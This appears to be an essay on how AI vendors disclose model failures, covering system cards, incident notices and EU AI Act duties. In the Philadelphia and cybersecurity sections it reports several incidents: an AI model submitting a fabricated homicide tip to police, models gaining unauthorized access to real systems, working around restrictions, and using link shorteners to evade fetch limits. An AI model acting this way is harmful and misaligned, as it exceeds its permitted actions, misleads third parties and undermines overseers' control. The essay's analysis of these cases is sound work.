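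The explanation for the invented citation was that the chatbot produces responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This is a weakness of language models in general, so a user who accepts the explanation has reason to doubt other companies' chatbots too. The explanation for the booking error, a missed time difference, gives much less reason to doubt them. Ashktorab and colleagues did not ask about other chatbots, but the first explanation should lower trust in them more than the second.

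The study measured which apology people liked, but not whether it changed their trust or later use. In every conversation, the chatbot corrected its mistake and the fictional user was satisfied. In real use, the replacement citation might also be invented.

People's separate ratings of the errors may be more useful to vendors. People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next response after the booking error than after the invented citation or the biased advice. In about 18% of the comments on the invented citation, people expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust, and in 20% they said their future trust would depend on how the chatbot performed. People in the second group need a way to find out how it performs, and an apology doesn't provide that.

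### What system cards contain

A system card is a vendor's report on a model's tests, limits and risks. For many models, it is the most detailed public account available. Because it covers a specific model rather than the whole brand, it could in principle help users avoid blaming one model for another's faults.

In practice, the cards concentrate on safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, focuses on topics such as safeguards, behavior during autonomous work, cheating on tests and misuse to produce weapons. Anthropic's card for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 also assesses capabilities in detail and lists corrections made since publication. Such a list would be a good place to record faults found after a model's release.

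Some cards compare failure rates across models. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model failed 0.8% of the time in one test of reckless behavior, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In a test of destructive behavior during coding that began with part of the model's response already written, Mythos Preview's rate was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed less often than the older model in both tests, but its rate was more than twenty times as high in the second test as in the first. To interpret a rate, users need to know which task it describes and how the testers set it up.

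OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, listed which new model replaced each older one. It also reported that the share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for the version that reasons before answering than for an earlier model, o3. This comparison helps users choose between the two, but they need the error rates themselves to decide how much to check, because a 65% reduction could be a fall from 40% to 14% or from 10% to 3.5%.

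Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed the products that offered the model and compared its test scores with those of its predecessor and competitors. Its description of known limitations mentioned hallucinations but gave no rate, although the test scores included measures of factual accuracy. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. A lawyer could not have worked out from any of these figures how often a particular chatbot would invent a court case.

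Little is known about whether ordinary users read or understand system cards. The experiments on how people generalize from AI failures gave participants news stories, sample answers or direct experience, but not system cards. Vendors also offer shorter versions. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub lets people select a model and read a summary of its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes it as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5 that is strongest at well-defined everyday tasks. This could help a user choose a model, but someone who has just seen Sonnet make a mistake needs to know how often it makes that mistake and whether Opus makes it too.

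An experiment could test whether such documents help users judge a model's reliability. One group would receive the full model card, another a one-page table of error rates by task, and a third nothing. All three would then estimate the model's accuracy on several tasks, including one the table didn't cover. If the group with the full card did no better than the group with nothing, the card would still be useful to researchers and regulators, but it would do little for users.

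### A false tip in Philadelphia

Even when a vendor names the model that failed, the public may notice only the brand. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's account, that the model was supposed to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about the case, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page had no description of the perpetrator.

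The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic notified them, and called the delay "unacceptable".

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the incidents into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around a limit on fetching webpages. The category descriptions refer only to "Claude", though the account of the police tip names Haiku 4.5.

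Headlines left out the model version. Three named only the company: *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026), *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Three others named both the company and Claude: Bot Mutiny's, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, 2026) and *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's article identified Haiku 4.5 in its third paragraph. Police1's headline, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), named neither the company nor the brand.

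At least one full article also left out the version. Mitchell wrote that nobody knew which Anthropic model was involved, a day after the company had named the model. Someone who saw only the seven headlines could have blamed Anthropic, Claude or AI, but not Haiku 4.5 in particular. The headlines are not a representative sample, though, and they don't show what readers concluded.

Blaming the company was partly reasonable. A small model invented a tip, which is limited evidence about how a larger Claude model would behave in the same situation. But Anthropic also wrote instructions that left room for the mistake and took more than two months to discover it. Those were failures of the company's testing, and they could affect any model it tests. As with the Cruise accident, a notice should therefore separate what the machine did from what the company did.

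### The vendor's interest

A vendor gains by describing a fault as isolated, since this protects the reputation of its other products. It can also gain by saying that all AI models have the fault, because customers then have less reason to switch to a competitor. Either claim may be true, but users can't judge it without seeing how the vendor reached it.

The first explanation of a failure can also leave out part of the cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered a July announcement that several models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. This explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't show whether they would have avoided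 accessing them if they had known the systems were real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) addressed that question in September. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. So the cause was partly the faulty connection and partly the model. The company reported this against its own interest and released the transcript so that others could analyze it. It also judged the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

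The September report also shows how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts the vendor counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, a rate roughly 2,500 times lower. Both rates are correct, but the second includes many transcripts in which such an incident could hardly have happened, so the first is much more relevant to someone who plans to use a model for security testing.

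Outside scrutiny can help correct a vendor's count. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the company found while gathering material to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, months before the company announced the other three.

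Vendors sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the organizations whose websites Claude had misused, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic could still let an outside evaluator see the full records and report whether the public summary was fair.

### What a useful notice contains

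Users need enough information to decide which other systems and tasks to trust less after a failure. Omitting any item in the table makes a particular mistake more likely.

| Information | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, and the products that use it | Blaming every model from the vendor, or missing another product with the same fault |
| Task | Giving up uses that still work well |
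| Error rate, and what the vendor counted | Treating a rare fault as common, or a common one as rare |
| Cause | Expecting the fault to stay in one product when others share its source |
| Results for other models | Switching to a model with the same fault |

The last item needs numbers too, because the meaning of "we found no problem" depends on how many questions the vendor tested. Suppose a vendor tries a second model on 50 legal questions, finds no invented cases and announces that the model is unaffected. A model that invents a case in 6% of its answers would pass this test about one time in 20. If the test had 1,000 questions, a model that invents a case in 0.3% of its answers would have about the same chance of passing.

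Suppose the company behind the law office's chatbot publishes this notice:

> Some users may have received inaccurate legal citations. This was an isolated issue, and we have now fixed it.

A lawyer can't tell from it which product was at fault, whether the summaries were affected or whether it is now safe to stop checking. With invented names and numbers, a better notice might read:

> From March 3 to April 10, our model A2 invented 60 of every 1,000 court decisions it cited in our tests, up from the usual 20. A2 runs both our chatbot and our legal research tool. An update had disconnected the model from our database of court decisions. Our newer model, A3, uses the same connection and invented 55 per 1,000. We repaired the connection on April 10 and repeated the tests with 1,000 citations from each model. A2 invented 20 and A3 invented 18, or about one in 50, so we still recommend looking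 up every case before relying on it. Errors in summaries of uploaded documents stayed at 3% throughout. We have not tested other companies' models.

Each colleague could use this notice. The one who switched from A2 to A3 would learn that the newer model had the same fault. The one who gave up AI altogether would learn that the summaries had not become worse. The one who moved to a competitor would find no evidence that the competitor's database connection had failed, but would still have to consider the other cause of invented cases.

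That second cause is the tendency to make up plausible text, which remained after the repair and which competitors' models may share. The vague notice obscures this cause by describing the whole problem as fixed. At a rate of one in 50, a brief with ten citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented case, if the errors are independent, compared with 46% during the fault. The repair was a large improvement, but checking is still necessary.

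Vendors should also avoid describing the model like a careless employee, since people judge AI less by human standards when its description is neutral. They should name the version and the task in the first sentence, because headlines will probably shorten whatever they publish.

Researchers should judge a notice by how accurate it makes people's expectations, not by how much trust it preserves. They could show some people the vague notice and others the detailed one, then ask both groups to estimate the error rates of A2, A3 and a competitor's model on citations and summaries. The better notice brings these estimates closer to the measured rates. In this example, it should leave people more worried about A3's citations in March and less worried about A2's summaries.

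### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose some information about reliability, but mostly to regulators and other businesses. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the makers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation for the authorities. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Makers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A legal publisher could use this information to decide whether a model suits its research tool, but the law doesn't require anyone to pass it on to the lawyer who uses the tool.

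People who use a chatbot directly have a narrower right. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies don't have to say how often the system is wrong.

The Act's most specific rules on accuracy cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who receives public benefits. Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for such a system to state its accuracy, how the maker measured it, and the known circumstances that could affect it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring.

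When the rules do apply, the instructions will go to the organization that uses the system. A benefits agency would see the accuracy figures but would tell claimants only that it was using a high-risk AI system. Claimants might still be able to look up the figures, because the Act provides for a public database that includes the instructions for many of these systems. The lawyer's chatbot would probably not be covered, because the high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law but not AI that helps lawyers do so.
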